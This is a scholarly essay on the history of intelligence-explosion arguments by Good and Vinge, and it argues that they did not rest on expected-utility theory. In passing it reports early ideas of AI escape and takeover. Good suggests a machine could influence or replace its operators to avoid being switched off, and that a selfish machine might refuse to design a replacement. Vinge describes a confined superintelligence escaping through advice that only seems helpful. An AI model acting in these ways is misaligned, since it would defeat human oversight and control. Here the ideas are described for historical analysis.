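# Early intelligence explosion arguments and their independence from utility theory

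## What the question is and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a process in which machines design more capable machines, which design still more capable ones, until they far exceed human ability. The statistician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a single invention would lead to this: an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. In the 1980s and 1990s the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the "Singularity", because he thought existing models of the future would fail beyond it. A circle of transhumanists, people who hope to overcome human limits through technology, took up the idea.

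Readers today often meet the idea of an intelligence explosion alongside the idea that a superintelligent machine would be an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the act whose possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, are worth most to it. The stock example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Because the two ideas so often appear together, it is natural to suppose that one grew out of the other. The question is whether people came to expect runaway machine improvement because they pictured AI as a utility maximizer, or whether they had other grounds.

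The answer matters because the maximizer picture has critics. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden 2023), a history of thought about AI and human extinction, observes that humans do not obviously choose their behaviour to maximize a utility function. Human-level intelligence therefore does not require doing so, though the chapter leaves open whether superintelligence might. If the critics are right, they undermine the expectation of a fast takeoff (a quick passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI) only if that expectation rests on the maximizer picture. If it has separate grounds, the criticism is less reassuring than it may seem. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of grave decisions arriving on timescales far shorter than human institutions can manage, which would be a problem whether or not the machines responsible maximized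 anything.

How quickly an AI becomes powerful is also a separate question from whether it is dangerous. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) defends the possibility of a very abrupt takeoff and remarks that whether an AI's rise to great power is good or bad depends on the AI's goals. A person could accept his view of the speed and reject utility functions as a description of the goals, or the other way round.

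Decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, is much older than Good's argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* traces its history back to Daniel Bernoulli, who argued in 1738 that a rich man, but not a pauper, might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. Frank Ramsey treated probabilities as degrees of belief in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their axioms for utility in 1944, and Leonard Savage followed in 1954 with a system that derives both probabilities and utilities from a person's preferences. Utility theory therefore predates the intelligence-explosion argument by decades, but it became the standard way to picture a future superintelligent machine only after that argument, in the 2000s according to Burden.

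### Improvement, explosion and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is the improvement of AI by AI, whether one system rewrites itself or many systems build successors. A simple example is a program that speeds up its own code, then uses the extra speed to search for the next speed-up. This process can continue forever without producing a large total gain. If the first rewrite makes the program 20 per cent faster and each later percentage gain is a fifth of the one before, the program never becomes more than about 26 per cent faster than it was at the start.

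An intelligence explosion requires the gains to continue. If each machine designs a successor 10 per cent more capable than itself, then after fifty generations the latest machine is about 117 times as capable as the first. This case differs from the program that stalls at 26 per cent in its returns to improvement, meaning how much further progress a given gain in AI capability produces. The example also assumes that capability comes in amounts one can compare and multiply. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explicitly makes a weaker version of this assumption as a simplification. He also indicates roughly how far "far behind" is, since a superintelligence in his sense exceeds the cleverest human by at least as much as the cleverest human exceeds a mouse.

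Nothing in the fifty generations fixes how long each one takes. At ten years apiece they fill five centuries, which would be an intelligence explosion without a fast takeoff. A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in days, months or a few years: say, a system that works about as well as a competent engineer in January and outclasses every human research team by the autumn. (Usage varies. Some writers keep "fast" for minutes, hours or days and call a takeoff of months "moderate".)

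A "hard" takeoff, one both quick and sudden, can also happen without recursive self-improvement, according to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles. A human team might find one algorithm that carries a system most of the way in a few months, with no AI contributing to the work. The site notes that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement by human researchers may produce large enough leaps for a hard takeoff before machines take over the job. It also reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion very likely but predicts a "slow" takeoff. That label can mislead, because he expects growth to start gradually but eventually become very fast.

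Chalmers distinguishes the intelligence explosion, in which machines get smarter, from a speed explosion, in which they get faster. He credits the speed explosion argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on those same computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit within four years. Chalmers says physics would stop the process well before speed became infinite. He calls the two explosions logically independent because the designers could get faster without getting smarter, or smarter without getting faster.

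A local takeoff is one in which a single system or project gains far more than the rest of the world. For example, one laboratory's system might go in a month from a slight lead to outperforming all its rivals combined. By contrast, the economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do the skilled work, and concluded that world output might double within months. That growth would be extremely fast by historical standards, but the gains would be spread across a whole economy. Yudkowsky adds that Hanson's model contains no agent smarter than any existing human, so he distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speedup.

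### Expected utility

The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent. For an act A:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o if the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number that measures how strongly the agent favours it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. If she leaves it at home, she either gets wet, with utility 0, or stays dry with her hands free, with utility 10, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. If she takes it, she is dry but encumbered whatever the weather, with utility 5. An expected utility maximizer therefore takes the umbrella, because 5 is greater than 4.

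If the numbers are instead 2 for wet, 4 for encumbered and 8 for free and dry, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella now scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the advice changes to leaving it. A maximizer's preferences must therefore determine how far apart the outcomes are, as well as how they rank. That is a lot to assume about a machine when we know only that it is clever.

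"Utility" in this sense need not mean pleasure or self-interest. Someone who prefers giving money away to spending it on dinners has a utility function like anyone else. The theory is also different from utilitarianism, the moral view that everyone's welfare counts equally.

An agent can fit the formula in two different ways. It might list the available acts, estimate the probabilities, multiply, add, and pick the act with the highest total. Or it might do none of this and still make the same choices as a program that does. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives an example of the second way. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as his budget allows but finds it taboo to put a price on a life. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life, rejects every option above $600,000, and happens to face none in between. An observer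 can describe him as pricing a life at $510,000 or, equally well, at $590,000, though Robert has neither figure in mind.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a description of this sort always exists for preferences that obey certain axioms. As a case that violates them, Arbital gives the example of a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap his mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, so he ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. No assignment of utilities to the three pizzas fits his choices. An observer could still describe him as a maximizer by assuming that he enjoys swapping and values it at more than a penny. But calling an agent a maximizer means less when observers have more freedom to redescribe what it values.

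Several philosophers also dispute the step from "one can represent this agent as a maximizer" to "this agent has probabilities and utilities". Their main reason, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that if one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility with coherent beliefs, one can also represent it as failing to maximize expected utility with incoherent beliefs, and the mathematics does not favour either description. Arbital claims more modestly that humans may be unable to spot the mistakes of an AI much cleverer than they are, so it would look coherent to them even if it sometimes wasn't. This claim is about how a finished superintelligence would appear from outside, and leaves open what goes on inside it and whether it had to be coherent to become so capable.

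### Three senses of independence

Two ideas are independent in time if one arose without the other. The test is to compare dates and then read the reasons the writers gave. Dates alone are not enough here because the early writers had decision theory available to them. Yudkowsky notes that Good was among the first advocates of Bayesian statistics, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and revises them as evidence comes in. Good could therefore have built his case on expected utility, and we have to read his text to see whether he did. Stated reasons can be incomplete, since writers leave out what seems obvious to them, but they are the best evidence of why someone held a view.

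One idea is logically independent of another if it does not need the other as a premise. We can test this by removing the premise and checking whether the argument still works. In its shortest form, Chalmers's intelligence explosion argument has two premises: there will be AI more intelligent than any human, and if there is, there will be AI far more intelligent still. Neither premise mentions utility, so the argument may seem independent of utility theory without further testing.

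An argument can depend on a premise it never states. The premise may be part of what a word means, and "intelligence" is the obvious word to check. It may also be part of a qualification. In the fuller version of his argument, Chalmers concludes only that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and his defeaters include disinclination, where a system able to build a better one does not want to. His argument therefore does involve motivation. But the claim that a machine wants something is far weaker than the claim that it maximizes expected utility, and an argument may need only the weaker claim.

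Omohundro (2008) argues that self-improving systems will come to represent their goals as utility functions. This step infers utility functions from self-improvement, so its premise about self-improvement does not depend on its conclusion about utility functions.

If one argument fails this test because it needs the maximizer premise, another may still reach the same conclusion without it. The more assumptions an argument can drop, the harder it is to refute. Muehlhauser (2012), for example, does not assume that intelligent machines will be conscious or that they will run on a classical computing architecture.

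Two ideas are independent in evidence if evidence against one does not count against the other. Ideas that are independent in logic may still not be independent in evidence, because two claims can share a cause even when neither is a premise of the other. For example, wet pavements do not make people carry umbrellas, but learning that it has not rained makes both less likely.

Refuting the maximizer picture can lower confidence in an intelligence explosion without bringing it close to zero. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone gives the maximizer picture a 50 per cent chance of being true, and thinks an explosion is 40 per cent likely if it is true and 20 per cent likely if it is false. Her overall probability of an explosion is then 30 per cent, and a decisive refutation of the maximizer picture would lower it to 20 per cent. If she instead learned that no explosion will happen,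 her confidence in the maximizer picture would also fall, from 50 per cent to about 43 per cent.

How much a criticism moves such numbers depends on what it attacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's companion entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four main challenges to the claim that expected utility theory describes all rational preferences: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. A machine that could not rank two goods, or that avoided gambles more than the theory allows, would not be an expected utility maximizer, but it might still be excellent at designing computer chips. People invent things even though expected utility theory predicts many of their choices badly. By contrast, if researchers found that highly capable systems never pursue any aim for longer than a few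 minutes, that would count against the maximizer picture and also give some reason to doubt that such systems could run a long research programme on their successors.

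## Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, 1959 to 1982

Others came close to the idea before Good. The mathematician John von Neumann, lecturing at the University of Illinois in December 1949, argued that automata able to build other automata have a critical size. Automata below that size can build only things simpler than themselves, but those above it can build things more complex than themselves, and this process "can become explosive". The computing pioneer Alan Turing, who had worked with Good to break German codes during the war, wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think they would probably soon outstrip us, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, reproduces both passages. Neither argument depends on what the machines prefer. Von Neumann argued from complexity even though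 he knew utility theory well, having published his axioms for it five years earlier.

In the same year as Turing's remark, Good (1951) wrote in *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* that a machine would probably go from being our intellectual inferior to our superior if it could do its own programming. He later cited this review as an early statement of the explosion idea, though the sentence describes a single threshold, not a runaway process.

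### The versions of 1959 and 1962

The runaway process appears in a report that IBM printed eight years later, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). The report is based on a lecture from the previous December and is mainly about the perceptron, Frank Rosenblatt's design for a network of artificial neurons. Rosenblatt wanted a machine that could learn, for example, to tell squares from circles without anyone programming in a definition of either.

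Good describes the explosion in four sentences. He writes that once people have a good enough machine, it "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He thinks an explosion will then clearly occur, people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and nobody will need to work. He says the result could be a utopia or human extinction, depending on how the machines deal with the problem. He therefore considers it most important that people give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

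This passage mentions the machine's aims only after the explosion has happened. Someone uses the machine as they would use a lathe, and its aims affect only how people fare afterwards.

Good does mention aims elsewhere in the report, where he defines learning for "an organization with an aim". Such an organization learns if it modifies its procedure in the light of experience in a way that tends to improve the procedure. He adds a higher type of learning, in which the organization improves its method of modifying procedures, and so on to still higher types. An automaton that detected it had found a better way of classifying its experiences could reward itself, without a teacher, by reinforcing the procedures that had led to it.

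So a learning machine does have an aim under Good's definition, but that aim can be as simple as sorting squares from circles. The definition doesn't require the machine to weigh outcomes by their probabilities, or to have a scale of value that covers every outcome it might bring about.

Good (1962) described the route in more detail in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton or better would cost only a small percentage more. They would educate this machine, teach it how they had built it and then "ask it to design" a bigger and much more economical one. An explosive development in science would follow, and a note defines "explosive" to mean much faster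 than any previous development in any science. He expected medicine to make major advances every month. He guessed the date would be 1978.

Here too, people start the process, this time by asking. Good discusses "motivation" (his quotation marks) later in the chapter, when he considers whether machines could also give useful political and economic advice. To the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain, he replies that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that machines might turn out to have feelings. A homing missile is far from an expected-utility maximizer, and Good's reply requires no motivation beyond the missile's closing on its target.

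In the 1962 chapter, the machine's motives matter to the explosion only because they might prevent it. Good suggests that a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace it, and he proposes permitting it to improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger.

The chapter also contains some of Good's doubts, which readers of the more famous paper miss. He wrote that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and that we might have to make do with machines that retrieve information, translate languages and write uninspired poetry at great speed. He thought the odds were against such a ceiling, but if there was one, he expected the explosive development to come from specially bred men and women of unprecedented genius. That proposal has aged badly, but it shows that Good was thinking about what happens when much cleverer minds work on science, whether those minds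 belong to machines or people.

In another note, Good raised the possibility that brains become impossible to organize above a certain size, as businesses and countries can, though he preferred other explanations of why people are not cleverer. An editor of the volume also cautioned that some problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a long time to make progress on them.

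### The premises of the 1965 argument

The version that everyone quotes comes from the 1965 paper (some citations date it 1966), which Good based on talks from October 1962 and January 1963. The argument occupies a few lines. He states the following:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
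3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.

He then concludes that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. To get there he needs three more premises, which he leaves unsaid:

4. Somebody, or the machine itself, uses this ability to design.
5. Each new machine is enough of an improvement on the last, including as a designer, to keep the process going.
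6. The steps come quickly.

Good's passage is simple and elegant, as the documentary filmmaker James Barrat says in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, but it isn't the proof he calls it, because any of its unstated premises could be false while everything Good states is true. Good's word "unquestionably" is therefore much too strong. A machine able to design a better one could simply never be used. Its best successor could be so slight an improvement that progress gradually stops. Or each step could take thirty years.

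Even the inference that the machine could design "even better machines" needs another premise. If the machine surpasses people at design, it can design better machines than people can, but not necessarily one better than itself. The inference works if people designed the machine, because it is then roughly the best that human designers can do, and a much better designer should be able to improve on it unless no better machine is possible.

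The gap is harder to close if people get their machine in some other way. Good pointed out in 1959 that people might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. An ultraintelligent machine built like that, perhaps by copying a brain and enlarging it, would owe most of its design to evolution. It would be a better designer than we are, but that would not guarantee that it could improve on what evolution produced. Good's 1962 proposal to teach the machine its own construction doesn't help much, since its teachers would not understand the construction either. The machine would have to work that out first. Perhaps it could, being so much cleverer than its teachers, but the argument would then need this as a further assumption.

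Good does address one of the missing premises, that a machine able to design a better one would do so. He mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that this difficulty could be overcome, since the machine could gradually improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. This is the only place in the 1965 argument where a machine's preferences matter, and they again appear as an obstacle.

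Good comes nearest to addressing the size of the gains in his reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that if people could build one, they could make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. His estimate concerns what extra money would buy for the first machine, not whether later machines could improve on their predecessors as easily. That depends on whether improvements get harder to find as designers get better.

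Good expected computers to send pulses perhaps a million times as fast as the brain does. This gives some reason to think the machine would design quickly, but less reason to think anyone could manufacture its designs quickly.

Two of the three unstated premises, the size of the gains and the time between them, depend mostly on which designs are possible, how hard they are to find and how long they take to build. A machine's motives could slightly affect the pace, since a reluctant machine may work more slowly. The third premise is that the ability to design gets used. If the argument needs utility theory anywhere, it needs it to explain this premise, but Good's explanation in 1959 and 1962 had already been that people would use the machine's ability.

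### The machine he expected

Most of the 1965 paper is about brains. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network with millions of units working at once, and that he could partly explain its behaviour with what he called the subassembly theory. He suggested giving the artificial neurons tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency would count as connected, and reinforcement would improve the tuning.

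The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that the brain represents a word or an idea by a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stay active together for up to about half a second. Good added subassemblies, smaller and more tightly connected groups within an assembly, which remain active after the assembly as a whole has died down, typically for about ten seconds. Subassemblies link one thought to the next by helping to determine which assembly fires next.

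Good's example is a man reciting the digits of pi from memory. Suppose he has one assembly for each digit from 0 to 9. A 6 is sometimes followed by 5 and sometimes by 2, so the assembly for 6 can't determine the next digit alone. But the earlier digits have left behind subassemblies that die out at different rates, so the pattern still active at any moment records which digits came recently and in what order. After 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, this pattern triggers the assembly for 5. If no run of six digits occurs twice in the first 500, he can recite all 500 this way.

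Good also used the theory to explain what meaning is for. If people can word every proposition in a hundred ways, a brain that stored links between wordings would need 100 × 100 = 10,000 links for each pair of associated propositions, while a brain that stored links between meanings would need only one. Good says that the figure of one hundred is a pure guess, but the saving is large on any plausible figure. He concludes that an ultraintelligent machine would need some physical representation of meaning for the same reason. The machine would not need a theory of meaning, because a network with the right parameters could learn what words mean as a child does, from positive and negative reinforcement.

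At the level of individual synapses (the junctions between neurons), learning works by small random changes in strength. A synapse that has just contributed to a success has a small chance of becoming a step stronger, and one that has gone unused for a while has a small chance of becoming a step weaker.

No part of this design lists possible outcomes, assigns them values and multiplies those values by probabilities. The closest thing to it is reinforcement, which in Good's scheme changes the strengths of connections after something has gone well or badly. Some readers may want to treat reinforcement as utility under another name, but the theory doesn't specify whether a machine trained this way would come to act as if it were pursuing reward or just acquire good habits.

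Good also declined to say how later machines would work. Ultraintelligent machines would design them all, he wrote, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is probably the best evidence in the paper that his argument did not depend on utility theory. He was confident of the explosion while professing not to know how almost any of the machines involved would work, which would be odd if his confidence had rested on their being expected-utility maximizers.

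### Where Good does use utility

Good's argument did not rely on utility theory, although he was familiar with decision theory. His 1952 paper "Rational Decisions" had recommended maximizing expected utility seven years before he described the explosion in print.

The phrase "maximize expected utility" occurs once in the 1965 paper, in a section on perception. According to Good, the rational procedure for a listener who hears a garbled word is to use Bayes' theorem to work out how probable each candidate word is, and then perhaps to select one or more of them, taking utilities into account. If the word was either "five" or "fire", for instance, the listener has reason to take "fire" seriously even when it is less likely. Good adds that a rational perceiver must also allow for the effort of calculation, which is why a brain or a machine benefits from replacing a messy signal with the nearest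 clean one and discarding the rest. The principle of expected utility therefore helps to explain why minds discard information, and Good uses this explanation in his theory of meaning, but he does not connect the principle with the intelligence explosion.

A different passage uses the same kind of reasoning without the name. Good wanted to know what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, since the first one would be very expensive. C. F. Carter had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes", "although the sign is uncertain". He doubted that anyone would put up more than about a millikeynes, or 100 million pounds, and weighed this sum against the chance of success. At face value, these figures imply that the project would break even with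 a one-in-a-billion chance of success, although if the sign is negative, the machine would not be worth having even for free. This is an extreme case of expected-value reasoning, but it concerns whether people should pay to build the machine and has no bearing on what the machine will do.

Removing both passages from the paper would leave the argument for an explosion unchanged, so the argument is logically independent of utility theory, at least as far as its stated premises go.

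Good did, however, expect a better mind to be more rational in at least one respect. He thought that people fall short of ideal rationality partly because probabilities are so hard to estimate, and that an ultraintelligent machine with a fast computer attached might come closer to the correct calculation. A Bayesian with this view might think it too obvious to mention that the machine would maximize expected utility. But the remark is about how accurately the machine estimates probabilities, and Good does not follow it with anything about what the machine values. When he discusses how the improvement would begin, people start it by asking the machine for a design or permitting it to grow.

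Good's own decision theory was also less strict than textbook decision theory. He regarded probabilities as only partially ordered, so for some pairs of events it may be impossible to say whether one is more probable or both are equally probable. An agent with such probabilities cannot always assign a single expected utility to an act, so it cannot always choose the act with the highest expected utility.

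Good came closest to connecting the intelligence explosion with utility theory in his 1982 paper "Ethical Machines". He observed that after 2,500 years, philosophers were nowhere near solving the problems that might have to be solved before anyone could design an ethical machine. *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces an alternative he thought nobody could rule out, which was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it for the answers. He guessed that the machine would agree with the principle of maximizing expected utility.

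Good did eventually associate ultraintelligence with expected utility, but his guess was about how the machine would answer an ethical question. The machine would have to exist and be ultraintelligent before it could answer. If the guess were wrong and the machine called the principle a mistake, that would be no reason to think it could not design a better machine. A machine could also agree with the principle without acting on it.

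### Docility and motivation

In the 1965 paper, Good calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us" how to keep it under control. Barrat notes that writers who quote the sentence often leave out the proviso. This omits Good's warning but does not change his argument for an explosion, because he had already asserted the explosion without conditions and the proviso applies only to the claim about inventions. If the machine is not docile, the improvement continues, but people would still need to make further inventions and might no longer be able to.

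Under the proviso, people learn from the machine how to control it, so it must cooperate before they know how to make it cooperate. Good does not explain how to arrange this. In Barrat's interpretation, Good did not believe that people could work out how to control the machine themselves.

By 1970 Good was more worried. In a paper on the social effects of computers, he argued that switching off the power would not be a reliable safeguard, because a clever enough machine could influence who its operators were and eventually replace them with robots. He concluded that people should watch the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians, and proposed an association to consider the implications. The comparison suggests that he had little theory in mind, since we worry about politicians' motives without supposing that they have consistent preferences over all outcomes.

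Good used the word "utility" in the same paper. He wrote that if machines without consciousness replaced us, their society would have zero utility, which he thought preferable to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery. Here again Good is assigning the utility, and the machines are part of what he evaluates.

Good seems to have become pessimistic later in life. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. According to Barrat, Good wrote a biographical note in 1998 for an IEEE Computer Society award, saying he suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". Barrat got the note from Good's long-time assistant and quotes from it. Nobody had read it aloud at the ceremony, so the evidence for this change of mind is one document that few people have seen.

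Good's stated reason was international competition, which he thought would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. In 1962 he had been cheerful about the same subject. He expected that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one. Between 1962 and 1998 he changed his mind about whether the outcome would be good for people. Nothing Barrat quotes suggests that he had stopped expecting machines to surpass us or had formed a new view about utility functions.

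### A design program with no aims of its own

We can test the argument on a machine without motives, such as a hypothetical program that designs computers and the software that runs on them. Engineers enter a specification, and the program searches for designs that meet it, prints the best one and stops. It has no preference about being switched off or about what happens to its designs, and it makes no plans between runs. The engineers ask for a better design program and a faster computer to run it on. They build the computer, install the new program and ask again.

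This program is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because it surpasses people only at designing machines. But his argument doesn't depend on the other abilities. The conclusion is narrower at first, since the machines leave us behind only as designers. To get the full conclusion, the engineers have to ask the program for machines that can also prove theorems, write prose and so on. Whether it can design such machines is a hard question about its ability.

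The engineers also provide a reason for the ability to be used, which Good left unstated. They may want to make money, fear a rival firm, or be curious about the result. Their preferences can be as inconsistent as anyone's, and a proof that no real system maximizes expected utility would not stop them from starting the next run.

The program does maximize something, since it gives each candidate design a score, perhaps for calculations per second, and prints the design with the highest score. But the score ranks only designs, not states of the world, and the program does not choose its own actions by their effects on the world. The engineers can change the scoring rule between runs without any resistance. Calling the score a utility function would tell us little, because a chess program has one in the same sense.

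A better objection is that designing a truly superior machine may be nothing like a single search. It may take months of research, in which the designer has to choose experiments, drop failing lines of work and divide its computing time among the rest. Perhaps nothing can do this without pursuing aims over long periods. If so, the program in the example is too passive for the job, and the engineers would have to give it an aim each time, as Good's 1959 definition of learning already supposes. That would be a real concession, but an aim such as "find a faster design by March" is much less than a utility function over everything that might happen.

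Keeping people in the loop slows the process. Suppose the program takes a month to produce the first design, and the engineers then need six months to build and test the machine. Even if later programs finish their designs in a minute, each generation still takes at least six months, so twenty generations take at least ten years. That could still be an intelligence explosion, but it would hardly be a fast takeoff. The engineers could shorten the delay by having machines do the building and testing too, and they would have good commercial reasons to do so. They could hand over these jobs one at a time, to programs with no broader goals than the first.

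## Vinge's Singularity and the discussion among 1990s transhumanists

Good's explosion starts with a machine that someone builds. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote fiction, thought it might also start with a computer network or an improved human being. He also gave much more weight to how little people can foresee about the world that follows, which Good had only touched on.

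Vinge's first argument was about unpredictability. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he recalls first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. It had occurred to him that if people ever made a machine as intelligent as themselves, the creative impetus would soon no longer come from people, and the results would be in some sense unknowable. He published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. In the passage that the dictionary reproduces, he compares the creation of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole and says the problem already troubled science-fiction writers. He says that to set a story more than a century ahead, they needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. The passage does not mention machines that design better machines.

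In the conversation *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, the transhumanist philosopher More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularizing the term "Singularity."

### Four routes to superhuman intelligence

The runaway process appears in Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay for a NASA symposium written ten years after the *Omni* piece. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He described four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways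 to improve the human brain.

Having four routes gave Vinge more confidence that one of them would work. How much confidence they add depends on whether they can fail separately. If each route had, for illustration, a 30 per cent chance of success and all four were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But Vinge says that all except biology depend largely on better computer hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would fall to 51 per cent.

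Vinge based his dates on progress in computer hardware, which had followed a steady curve for decades. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence was created before 2005 or after 2030. He gave specific years because an acquaintance had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years.

Vinge took seriously the possibility that he was wrong about the hardware. At a workshop in 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and most participants expected parity in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, which could leave computers short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge thought, computers would become very powerful, but there would be no runaway, because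 hardware progress would level off when people could not automate the increasingly complex design work.

Vinge thought that computer networks and human-computer interfaces were probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than the AI projects most people have in mind, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans. He called this approach "intelligence amplification". He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers enter chess tournaments, and he thought the Internet might bring about the Singularity before anything else did.

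### Why each step would come sooner

Vinge uses an analogy with evolution to argue that faster minds would speed up progress. Animals can adapt to a problem, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests a new trait by whether the animals that have it survive. People can imagine the results of an action and drop a bad idea without trying it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that run such simulations even faster would speed up progress again. Vinge sees no reason why this progress would not include creating still more intelligent minds, on an even shorter timescale.

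His reasoning has four steps:

1. Progress comes from trying out possibilities and keeping what works.
2. It goes faster when the trials take place in a mind instead of in the world.
3. Superhuman minds will run these trials much faster than people do.
4. They will use some of that speed to create more intelligent minds, which will be faster again.

None of these steps depends on what the minds value, except that the fourth assumes somebody will put the speed to this use.

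The argument's weak point is how much of the work a mind can do by simulation. An engineer can test a bridge on a computer because other people have already measured the strength of steel. But to learn how a new alloy behaves, somebody has to make some and load it until it breaks. A faster mind still has to wait for such tests, just as the design program in the earlier example had to wait for engineers to build and test each machine.

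The analogy is also less helpful than it looks because the step from animals to people introduced a new way of testing ideas, while the next step, as Vinge describes it, only makes that method faster. Vinge knew that speed has limits, and doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight in a thousand years of thinking. He called a human-like mind that merely runs fast "weakly superhuman". "Strong superhumanity" would require a better kind of mind, and he thought the best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about such minds. But his argument about faster simulation gives little reason to expect them.

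Vinge did not claim to have a proof. In the essay, he asks what happens "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the first superhuman mind appears, and says he has only analogies to offer. Five years later, he called a very rapid transition a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence, and again said he was reasoning mostly by analogy with past progress.

### Competition between people and states

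Vinge explains, as Good did not, why people would build these minds even if they feared them. He argues that every advance in automation brings an advantage in business, war or even art, so a country that forbids one only ensures that somebody else gets it first. He concludes that if the Singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands the threat and is terrified of it.

Vinge's argument about competitive pressure rests on human motives. It requires only that enough governments or firms would rather take the risk than fall behind, not that they maximize expected utility or that the machines want anything. It explains well why one country would find it hard to keep a ban while its rivals pressed on, and so makes a strong case that the pressure exists. His case that nobody could resist the pressure is much weaker, because the argument does not rule out an agreement in which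 all the rivals stop and check on one another.

Vinge expected safety measures to fail, partly because of competitive pressure. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology, had proposed keeping superhuman machines under strict rules or in physical confinement while people examined their results. Vinge replied that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. To show why confinement would fail, he asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One hour for the masters would be about 114 years for the prisoner, who Vinge thought could surely devise advice that seemed helpful but would also set him free.

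Vinge does assume here that the imprisoned mind wants to escape. But this is a single preference, and he uses it to argue that the machine would be hard to control. His argument about how fast machines improve does not depend on it. He also criticizes Good here for missing the most disturbing consequence of his own idea, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

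### Minds that merge and split

Vinge's 1993 essay contains no utility function. The closest it comes is a remark about a rule: treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Vinge remembered the rule from Good but could not find the source. He found the idea wonderful but said its "game-theoretic payoff" was hard to put into words.

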